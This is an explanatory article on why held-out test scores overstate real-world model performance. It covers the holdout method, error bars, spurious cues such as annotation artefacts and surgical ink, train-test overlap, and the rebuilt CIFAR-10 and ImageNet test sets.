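# Why held-out test sets overstate how models perform on real-world inputs, and what re-collected benchmarks show

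## What does a score on a held-out test set promise?

A held-out test set is a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and use afterwards to estimate how well the model will do on new inputs. The examples might be photographs labelled with the object they show, passages of text with questions and answers, or programming tasks with checks that a correct solution passes. The score is usually the percentage of examples the model gets right, and researchers rely on such scores to argue that one model is better than another.

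Testing on held-out data goes back to the 1950s. As Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Bill Highleyman outlined many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and mailed his dataset to other researchers. The practice became the norm in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tired of funding grand promises about artificial intelligence, gave researchers a concrete problem and public training data, and tested their systems on data it had withheld. In the field today, a benchmark consists of a problem, a dataset with a fixed split, a scoring rule and a public ranking.

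Researchers can check whether scores hold up on fresh data by building a benchmark a second time and running the same models on it. The results have varied. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and models lost 11 to 14 percentage points. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues rebuilt a reading-comprehension test from Wikipedia articles, and the average difference was about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Interpreting these results requires knowing what can be inferred from the original score, which is less than people commonly assume.

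### The holdout method

Someone gathers labelled examples and randomly splits them into a training set and a test set. The learning algorithm fits the model to the training set, while the test set stays aside until the model is finished. Using the test set to estimate the model's accuracy is called the holdout method. A model can score perfectly on its training examples by storing the answers, so its training score is poor evidence of how it performs on other examples.

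What the test score estimates is a quantity nobody can observe directly. Suppose that the examples come from a source which produces different inputs and labels with certain fixed probabilities. Those probabilities are the source's distribution. A source of handwritten digits, for instance, produces some proportion of sevens, and some proportion of those have a bar through the stem. Call the distribution D and the test set S. Then there are two accuracies:

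- A(S), the share of the examples in S that the model labels correctly;
- A(D), the probability that the model labels correctly a new example drawn from D.

Anyone can compute A(S), but the developer wants to know A(D), the score the model would get on an endless supply of examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who use errors rather than accuracies, list three conditions that together justify inferring A(D) from A(S). The model must be independent of the test data. The test examples must be independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. And there must be enough of them. If all three conditions hold, the average over the test examples will settle close to the true value, by the law of large numbers.

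In practice, the most visibly strained condition is that the model is independent of the test set S. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that developers rarely use a test set only once, and that a model chosen because it did well on S is no longer independent of S. Some guarantees still hold under such reuse, but they are weaker.

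We cannot test the i.i.d. assumption directly, and for photographs or prose nobody can write down the distribution D. In practice, D is whatever the collection procedure tends to yield, which depends on the search engine that supplied the images, the year, and the instructions given to the labellers. Shuffling the pool makes the training and test sets resemble each other, but it doesn't make the pool resemble data from anywhere else.

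Shuffling also does not make dependent examples independent. In some datasets, called grouped datasets, several rows belong to the same underlying object. A random split puts rows from the same object in both the training and test sets, so the test partly measures whether a model can recognise objects it has already seen. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares random splits with splits that respect the groups, testing the same six kinds of model under both kinds of split on two grouped datasets. On one dataset, musk, almost every model's error fell to zero under the random split, while the task remained challenging under the grouped split. The other dataset also became much easier under the random split, and the ranking of the models changed on both.

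### The margin of error

Where the conditions do hold, the size of the likely error is easy to work out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for questions marked right or wrong. If a model scores p on n questions, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Take a model that gets 90% on 10,000 examples. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 points, and the interval is about 0.6 points either way, from 89.4% to 90.6%. The "95%" describes the method: if one drew fresh sets of 10,000 examples over and over and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain A(D).

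Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. With 1,000 examples, the same 90% score has a margin of 1.9 points either way. With 164, the number of problems in the Python coding test HumanEval, the margin is 4.6 points. The formula becomes unreliable on small test sets because it assumes the average score follows a bell curve. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the formula below a few hundred questions.

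The naive standard error also fails when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several answers wrong together. When Miller allowed for this on real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled on a mathematics test of 250 problems, each given in ten languages. A test with thousands of questions can therefore be only as precise as one with hundreds of independent questions.

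Most benchmark builders skip these steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 16.0% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test when comparing results. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks, which is what gives a confidence interval its meaning. For the rest, the source that the questions supposedly represent is only an assumption.

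Even a correctly computed interval covers only sampling error, the luck of which examples landed in the test set. If a model that reads X-rays scores 90% on ten million images from one hospital, its interval is about 0.02 percentage points either way. That interval doesn't cover the model's accuracy at the hospital across town, which may have different machines and different patients. More data from the same source narrows the interval around A(D) but doesn't make D any more like the inputs the model will receive in use.

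A score can be read more narrowly still, as describing performance on only the questions in the benchmark. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one model is better on these questions but may not be better on another set like them.

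### Three parts of a drop

Now suppose that someone collects a new test set S', and a model does worse on it than on S. The new examples come from a distribution D', which may or may not match D. For their ImageNet experiment Recht and colleagues wrote the change as a sum of three terms. They used error rates; in accuracies it reads

A(S) − A(S') = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D')] + [A(D') − A(S')]

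The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation is true whatever the numbers are. Its use is that each bracket has a different cause.

A(S) − A(D), the adaptivity gap, is how much the old score overstates the model's accuracy on the old source because developers chose or tuned the model using results on S. It also includes sampling error in S, which is small for a large test set. A(D) − A(D'), the distribution gap, is how much less accurate the model is on the new source than on the old. A(D') − A(S') is sampling error in the new test set. Recht and colleagues call this last term the generalization gap, which can be confusing because it includes only random error. The usual confidence interval applies to it because the model had no contact with S' before the test.

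In an invented example of how the terms combine, a model scores 92% on an old test set and 82% on a new one, each with 10,000 examples. Either of the two sets of hidden facts below would produce exactly those scores.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old test score, A(S) | 92 | 92 |
| True accuracy on old source, A(D) | 90 | 83 |
| True accuracy on new source, A(D') | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| New test score, A(S') | 82 | 82 |
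| Adaptivity gap | 2 | 9 |
| Distribution gap | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Sampling error | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total drop | 10 | 10 |

In Case 1 the old score was nearly accurate, though sampling error raised it slightly, and the new examples are harder for the model. In Case 2 the model was never much better than 83%, and years of tuning produced the other nine points. More varied training data, or a model that copes better with variation, would help in Case 1. Case 2 requires a fresh test set and some scepticism about the published record.

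Results from one model can't separate the effects of adaptivity, distribution shift and sampling error. The experimenter can measure accuracy on the two test sets, A(S) and A(S'), but would also need the accuracies on the underlying distributions, A(D) and A(D'), which can't be observed. Only sampling error has a known limit. At 82% accuracy on 10,000 examples, it is unlikely to exceed about 0.8 points. Adaptivity and distribution shift could account for the other nine or so points in any proportion.

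Testing many models helps because the two explanations predict different patterns across them. Researchers usually develop models for a well-known benchmark over many generations, tuning each generation against the results of the last. Recht and colleagues reasonably assume that later models have had more exposure to the test set and so have larger adaptivity gaps. Take three models, oldest first, that score 80, 86 and 92 on the old test. If tuning to the test explains the drop, their new scores might be 79, 82 and 83, with smaller gains because part of each improvement applied only to the old test's examples. If the new source is harder, the scores might be 68, 75 and 82, with every model scoring lower but the later gains intact.

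Recht and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this inference. If tuning inflated every model's old score by about the same amount, the pattern would look the same as if the new test set came from a harder source. Ruling that out would take a new test set from exactly the old distribution, so that the distribution gap is zero. A benchmark's builders could arrange this by splitting their original pool into two test sets and keeping one hidden for several years, but Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden set for the benchmarks they rebuilt. A re-collected benchmark is the next best option, though the size of its distribution gap is always debatable.

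### What people use the score for

A single figure of 90% can support at least three claims, and they need different amounts of help.

The most modest interpretation of a 90% score is that the model will get about 90% of further examples right if they are produced in the same way as the test set. The holdout method supports this interpretation when its conditions hold, and a confidence interval applies only to this interpretation.

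A claim that one model is better than another is in one respect easier to defend. Two models tested on the same questions tend to fail the same hard ones, so much of the chance variation from which questions were chosen affects both scores and cancels in the comparison. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question. Suppose two models score 90% and 91% on the same 1,000 questions. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points either way. A paired comparison reduces it to about 1.8 points if the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. The one-point lead is still smaller than that margin, but on 10,000 questions the paired margin would be under 0.6 points and the lead would be clear.

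Models can also keep their ranking on data from a new source even when their accuracies change a lot. If every model loses ten points on the new data, the original scores greatly overstated accuracy there, but the order stays the same. The ranking holds as long as the drops are similar across models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt goes as far as to call rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they replicate across image datasets and accuracies do not. Hardt is less confident about language models trained on web text, since one model may have trained on more material close to the test than another.

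Most people care about how the model will behave in use, and claims about that need the most evidence beyond the score itself. Inputs in use have to resemble the test inputs in the ways that affect the model's performance. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Exam writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers. The task has to match as well, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks.

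The scoring rule also has to reward what the user needs. The ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that a model could be marked correct on a picture of a miniature schnauzer by guessing that breed along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". For a decision to deploy, they add conditions that accuracy alone cannot establish, namely that acting on the scores serves the purpose at hand, treats different groups of people fairly, and does no wider damage. A model that is right 90% of the time may spread its errors evenly across its users or fail nearly all of one tenth of them.

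## How can a random split hide what a model has learned wrongly?

A model that relies on a feature that gives the right answer in nine tenths of its cases can fail most of the other tenth. A spurious cue is a feature that goes with the right answer in one dataset but has no lasting connection with it. Such cues usually come from how the data was collected. A random split leaves a cue about as common and as reliable in the test set as in the training set, so a model that learns the cue in training can use it to score well on the test.

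*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion diagnosis network that relied heavily on ink. Doctors had drawn surgical markings around lesions they judged cancerous, and these showed in the photographs. The ink helps on photographs from the same archive, including those a random split holds out for testing. It won't help when the model is used to assist with a diagnosis, because nobody will have marked the lesion yet.

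### A cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time

In an invented version of this case, the ink matches the diagnosis in 90% of archived photographs, meaning that the lesion is either cancerous and marked or harmless and unmarked. At the clinic where doctors will use the model, staff mark lesions for unrelated reasons, and the ink matches the diagnosis only 50% of the time. The lesion's shape is enough to determine the diagnosis in 60% of cases. In the other 40%, a guess from the shape is right 70% of the time. The figures for shape are the same in both places, and in each place the ink is equally reliable whatever the shape.

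A model that uses only the shape scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% both on the archive and at the clinic. A model that uses only the ink scores 90% on the archive and 50% at the clinic. A model that uses the shape when it is clear and the ink otherwise scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% on the archive but 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% at the clinic.

| Model uses | Accuracy where ink agrees with diagnosis | Accuracy where ink disagrees | Held-out score (ink agrees 90%) | Score in use (ink agrees 50%) |
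|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Ink only | 100 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| Shape, then ink | 100 | 60 | 96 | 80 |

The third model scores 96% on the held-out set, eight points above the shape-only model, but only 80% at the clinic, eight points below it. The distribution gap accounts for the entire 16-point drop.

When the ink matches the diagnosis, the third model is as accurate at the clinic as in the archive, and the same is true when the ink doesn't match. Only the proportions of the two kinds of photograph change. Sorting the held-out photographs by whether the ink matched the diagnosis would therefore have revealed the 60%, but only someone who already suspected the ink would have thought to do it.

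### Training on one image dataset and testing on another

A researcher who doesn't know what the cues are can still detect them by testing a model on someone else's data. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) trained the same kind of classifier on each of six image datasets with labelled cars and people, then tested every classifier on all six. Performance was measured by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier ranks images containing the object above those without it. Car classifiers averaged 53.4 on test images from their own dataset and 27.5 on the other five. Person classifiers fell from 43.7 to 23.4. Each test set counts equally in both averages, so harder test sets can't explain the difference.

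The drop varied widely between datasets. Car classifiers trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on that dataset and 26.7 on the others, while those trained on PASCAL VOC scored 35.2 and 32.6. Person classifiers trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets (33.9) than on ImageNet (20.7), mainly because two of the other datasets were much easier.

Torralba and Efros also trained a classifier to tell which of 12 datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When they showed a classifier only cropped cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views of cars, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars. Keyword searches, photographers' habits, and labellers who draw the line between categories in different places all contribute to such differences. The choice of counterexamples also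 contributes, because a dataset can include only a tiny sample of everything that isn't a car.

These classifiers used hand-designed image features and at most 500 positive examples each, so the size of their drop is a poor estimate of how much current networks would drop.

### Language inference from half the input

Text datasets have cues too, and in one well-studied case researchers traced them to the instructions given to the people who wrote the examples. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers were asked to read a premise and write one hypothesis of each kind.

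Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset covering more genres, it scored 53.9%, and 52.3% on a test set from genres outside the training data. The change of genre made little difference, presumably because the workers followed similar instructions throughout.

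The workers had taken shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they tended to add a purpose or a cause. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts, and suspect that some were prompted by the example in the guidelines, which turned running dogs into animals outdoors.

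They then sorted the test examples into an Easy set that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and a Hard set that it got wrong. The best of the three full models they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. If the cues no longer predicted the label, the hypothesis-only classifier would be right about a third of the time, so about a third of the examples would be Easy. If the full model's accuracy on each set stayed the same, it would then score about 80% overall. This estimate is rough, because Hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cues.

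McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MultiNLI's training set, this rule is right for 2,158 examples and wrong for 261, or right 89% of the time. They used templates to generate a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs, in which the rule or a narrower version of it fails half the time. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". All four models they tested scored well on MultiNLI, but most of their scores were below 10% on the HANS pairs where the rule fails. Guessing would score 50%. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS.

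MultiNLI's own test set could hardly have revealed the problem, because the 261 contradicting examples make up less than 0.07% of the training set. On a test set with the same mix, a model that failed every such example would lose less than a tenth of a point. Fixing the problem also barely changed the MultiNLI score, which went from 84.1% to 84.4% when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data of BERT, a language model from Google. BERT then did very well on HANS. But HANS doesn't measure how often such sentences come up in use, so a near-zero score on it is not an estimate of a model's accuracy in use.

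Using language models to write the examples has not removed the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that see only the hypothesis also do well on sentences written by three language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on another model's than on SNLI, so the models may introduce similar cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model again learned from SNLI to treat "not" and "nobody" as signs of contradiction.

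### Chest X-ray questions without the X-ray

The same check works on models that answer questions about images, if the image is removed instead of the premise. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied it to ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned a small text-only language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the public training set, without the images. On the held-out test set, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

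Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA and the evaluation included a private test set. A model can't memorise private questions, but it can still exploit any textual cues they share with the public ones. The comparison with radiologists also makes the model look better than it should. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that systems can exploit spurious correlations between training and test examples, while people cannot.

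Asadi and colleagues also gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six other benchmarks without the images or video. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, since one benchmark has only yes/no questions, on which random guesses score about 50%. But on MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, where random guesses would score about 20%, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 44% without images and 61.5% with them. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' web training data.

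To get a fairer comparison, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained on each of three benchmarks, and the ranking of the models changed on two of them. GPT-5.1's MicroVQA score fell to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter seems to overcorrect, because it discards questions that models guessed correctly by luck and keeps those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute.

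### Test questions that repeat training questions

A random split can also reward memorization. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three collections of factual questions that their builders had split at random. None contained exact duplicates. For 1,000 test questions from each collection, annotators looked for a paraphrase among the training questions with similar answers. They found one for 27.5% to 33.6% of the test questions, depending on the collection. Most pairs differed by a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

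Lewis and colleagues then scored models separately on each kind of question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Open Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries. Fusion-in-Decoder retrieves Wikipedia passages before it answers, BART answers from memory, and the lookup program finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer.

| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training set | Only the answer in training set | Neither |
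|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART scores no better overall than a program that can only copy. Whether Fusion-in-Decoder's 51.4% overstates its performance depends on how it is used. People repeatedly ask search engines the same questions, and if repeats are as common in use as in the test set, the average is an accurate estimate. For someone with a new question, 34.5% is closer, though perhaps too low, because questions whose answers never appear in training tend to have rarer answers and may be harder anyway.

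### Equal scores, different models

In the ink example, a model had to use the cue to get the best held-out score. In other cases, a model that ignores such a cue would score just as well as one that uses it, so the held-out test gives no reason to prefer either one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with about the same held-out score. Which model it returns may depend on the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the model's starting weights.

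In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out data, but their scores on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. On ImageNet, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The average fell because of an ordinary distribution gap that affects every copy, but the wider spread indicates underspecification. Ten copies of a model for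 diagnosing diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

Some of the spread between seeds comes from chance in which examples are in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over the whole distribution. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of that spread reflected real differences between the trained models. That chance variation could not produce a range of 66 points on HANS. A result on a test like HANS therefore applies to one trained model, and a developer who retrains with a new seed has to run the test again.

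### Other splits, and the case for the average

Researchers disagree about whether a different split would help. Many language datasets come with a standard split, often based on the order in which texts were published or sampled. Gorman and Bedrick showed in 2019 that systems rank differently on standard splits than on random ones, and argued for random splits. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) reports that random splits consistently overestimated performance on new samples on a range of language tasks, and that standard splits gave slightly better estimates. It also covers splits by a property such as sentence length, and adversarial splits, which make the training and test sets as different as possible.

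Repeating a random split shows whether a ranking depends on one lucky division of the data, but it can't show how the systems would do on data from elsewhere. An adversarial split comes closer to showing that, though it may understate performance. No split removes a cue that runs through the whole dataset. For example, dividing SNLI by sentence length would leave the workers' negations in both the training and test sets. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* therefore recommends collecting more varied data, with adversarial splits as the fallback.

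In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) accept that a large and diverse test set may be a good measure of average performance, but object that it misses the worst cases. The ink example supports both points. If the ink agrees with the diagnosis in a share *a* of cases, the third model scores 60 + 40*a* per cent. It would score 96% at any clinic where agreement was 90%, and would do better than the shape-only model wherever agreement was above 70%. But even at the first clinic, all its errors fall on patients whose ink disagrees with the diagnosis, and it gets 40% of those patients wrong.

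## What happened when CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were collected again?

Torralba and Efros moved classifiers between datasets that different groups had built for different purposes, so a large drop was not very surprising. Recht and colleagues tried to change as little as possible. They repeated the procedures used to build the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, then ran existing models on the new images. If the new test sets had matched the old ones perfectly and the models had not been tuned to the old ones, the old and new scores would have differed by only about a point in either direction.

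Two plausible guesses about the benchmarks turned out to be wrong. One was that researchers had probably tuned more models to CIFAR-10's test set, since the dataset is small and experiments on it take little compute. The other was that models trained on ImageNet might perform better on new pictures, since its images are larger and far more varied.

### Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 test set

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, including 10,000 in the test set. Each is 32 pixels square and belongs to one of ten classes, such as airplane, cat or truck. The images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that researchers gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Paid students picked out the pictures that fitted each class, and CIFAR-10's builders checked their choices.

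Tiny Images still had unused pictures under every keyword that CIFAR-10 drew from, so Recht and colleagues could collect new ones from the same keywords. They found each CIFAR-10 image's keyword by looking up its exact copy in Tiny Images. The mix of keywords also mattered, because the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and a new test set full of airliners would have tested something different. The team took the 25 most common keywords in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and matched their proportions.

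One member of the team then took the students' role, looking through the existing CIFAR-10 images for each keyword and choosing new ones from the remaining images for that keyword, about 9,000 in all. A second member took the original researchers' role and removed images that were unclear or broke the original labelling instructions. The team sampled from the rest and removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, which left 2,000 images, now known as CIFAR-10.1. They kept the set small partly because using every image available for a keyword might have meant accepting odd or doubtful ones. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete.

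### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The labels of its official test set are secret, so most papers report accuracy on a separate validation set of 50,000 images, which researchers also use for tuning. Recht and colleagues rebuilt this validation set, which in practice serves as ImageNet's held-out test set.

Almost all of those images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team searched Flickr for each class's name and its synonyms, at first limiting the search to photos taken and uploaded in the year after 11 July 2012, the day after ImageNet's final release. Searching the original period risked finding only photos that ImageNet had left out, or near-copies of its pictures. For classes that had too few photos, they extended the search by another year. They sorted the results by upload date because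 Flickr's "relevance" ranking might depend on models trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

Many candidate images didn't show the right object, so the team hired workers to check them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, as ImageNet's builders had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images for one class, with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and ticked every photograph that contained the object, even if something partly hid it. Drawings and paintings didn't count. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share of them who ticked it is the image's selection frequency. For example, an image ticked by eight out of ten workers has a selection frequency of 0.8.

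ImageNet's builders accepted an image when enough workers agreed on it, but they never published the threshold for each class. Even with the thresholds, the team re-collecting the images in 2018 could not have rehired the workers from 2010 to 2012. The team therefore hid at least six original validation images in every grid, so that the same workers judged both old and new images.

Selection frequencies vary a lot between classes. Workers nearly always agreed about African elephants, but many confused "nail" (the fastener) with fingernails. For each class, the team therefore sorted the judged validation images into five bands by selection frequency and drew ten new images in roughly the same proportions. The resulting 10,000 images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones.

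Finally, members of the team looked at every image and replaced those that were wrong, unclear or atypical. At one stage, about half of the images of great white sharks showed museum models or statues. The set stopped changing after 33 rounds of review. Removing bad images should have made the test easier, and it did raise one standard network's accuracy by about four points. The result is the main version of ImageNetV2.

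### How far the scores fell

The team tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet, ranging from methods that predate modern neural networks to the best models of 2018. All of them did worse on the new images. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
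| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (worst) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues report drops of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, though a few of the strongest networks lost slightly less than 11. They also scored the ImageNet models by the competition's more lenient rule, which allows five guesses, and the best model fell from 96% to 90%. The best competition entries had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop equals about five years of progress.

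The models' rankings hardly changed. No model moved more than four places on CIFAR-10 or five on ImageNet. PNASNet went from first to third on ImageNet, but the top four models were within 0.1 points of each other on the new images, so that change means little.

A model's old score also predicts its new one well. The fitted lines are

new = 1.69 × old − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 (ImageNet)

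For the Wide ResNet, the first line gives 1.69 × 95.9 − 72.7 = 89.4, and the real score was 89.7. For ResNet-152, the second line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7, and the real score was 67.0. Recht and colleagues show that a simple model of image difficulty could produce such a relationship, but they don't claim that it is the true explanation.

The slopes are the main evidence about what caused the drops. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new images for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If tuning to the old test set had caused the drops, the gain on the new images should have been less than one point.

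Recht and colleagues take this to mean that more accurate models are also more robust. That conclusion depends on whether robustness is measured by the accuracy lost or by the relative increase in errors. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The worst model lost 15.4 points, and its error rate roughly doubled, from 16.7% to 32.1%. Someone who has to deal with the mistakes might not consider the best model more robust.

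### Three ImageNet test sets from one pool

To find out how much of the ImageNet drop came from the choice of images, Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, each with ten images per class. They reviewed all three by hand to remove wrong labels. MatchedFrequency is the set described above. For Threshold0.7, they drew images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and for TopImages, they took the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequency.

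| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change from old score | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | | 78.3 |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | 67.0 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | 75.3 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | 80.3 |

The average score differs by about 14 points between the first and last of the new sets. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and some small networks designed to match it. Yet all three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, and on average more than 70% of workers selected the images in each. If the team had built only TopImages, they would have reported that ImageNet scores slightly understate accuracy on new pictures.

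MatchedFrequency is arguably the fairest comparison, because the workers selected its images about as often as the old ones. But even when Recht and colleagues compared old and new images within the same selection-frequency band, models did worse on the new ones, by about 20 points in the middle bands and 5 to 10 points in the highest and lowest. Either the new images were harder in some way that the workers' selections didn't capture, or those selections were a poor basis for matching the two sets. Later researchers found a statistical bias in the matching, which accounts for part of the drop.

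### Explanations that did not work

Recht and colleagues tested several more ordinary explanations, mostly on CIFAR-10, where retraining a model is cheap.

The new CIFAR-10 test set excluded near-duplicates more strictly than the original did. About 800 of the 10,000 original test images, or 8%, closely resemble a training image, and most models get 99% to 100% of those right. If a model scores 93% overall and 100% on the near-duplicates, its accuracy on the rest, *x*, satisfies 0.92*x* + 0.08 × 100 = 93, so *x* is about 92.4. Near-duplicates therefore explain only about 0.6 points of the drop, which is more than 8 points.

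To check whether the models' settings suited only the old images, the team tried other learning rates and other amounts of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The best combination raised a VGG model's score on the new test set from 85.3% to 85.8%. The new set also had slightly too few ships, but correcting this raised the weaker models' scores by only about 0.3 points and didn't improve the best model's score.

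The researchers also checked whether models had been tuned to the particular images in the old CIFAR-10 test set. They divided the training set into five parts, held out one part at a time, and trained on the other four plus the old test set. Such tuning should have made the models do worse on the held-out part than on the old test set. A VGG model scored 93.5% to 94.0% on the five parts, compared with 93.6% on the old test set and 84.9% on the new one. A similar check on ImageNet also showed no drop.

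This reshuffling provides evidence against adaptive overfitting without relying on a comparison of older and newer models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers had also spent years choosing models that do well on those training images. But it does show that no amount of reshuffling the original data would have revealed the drop.

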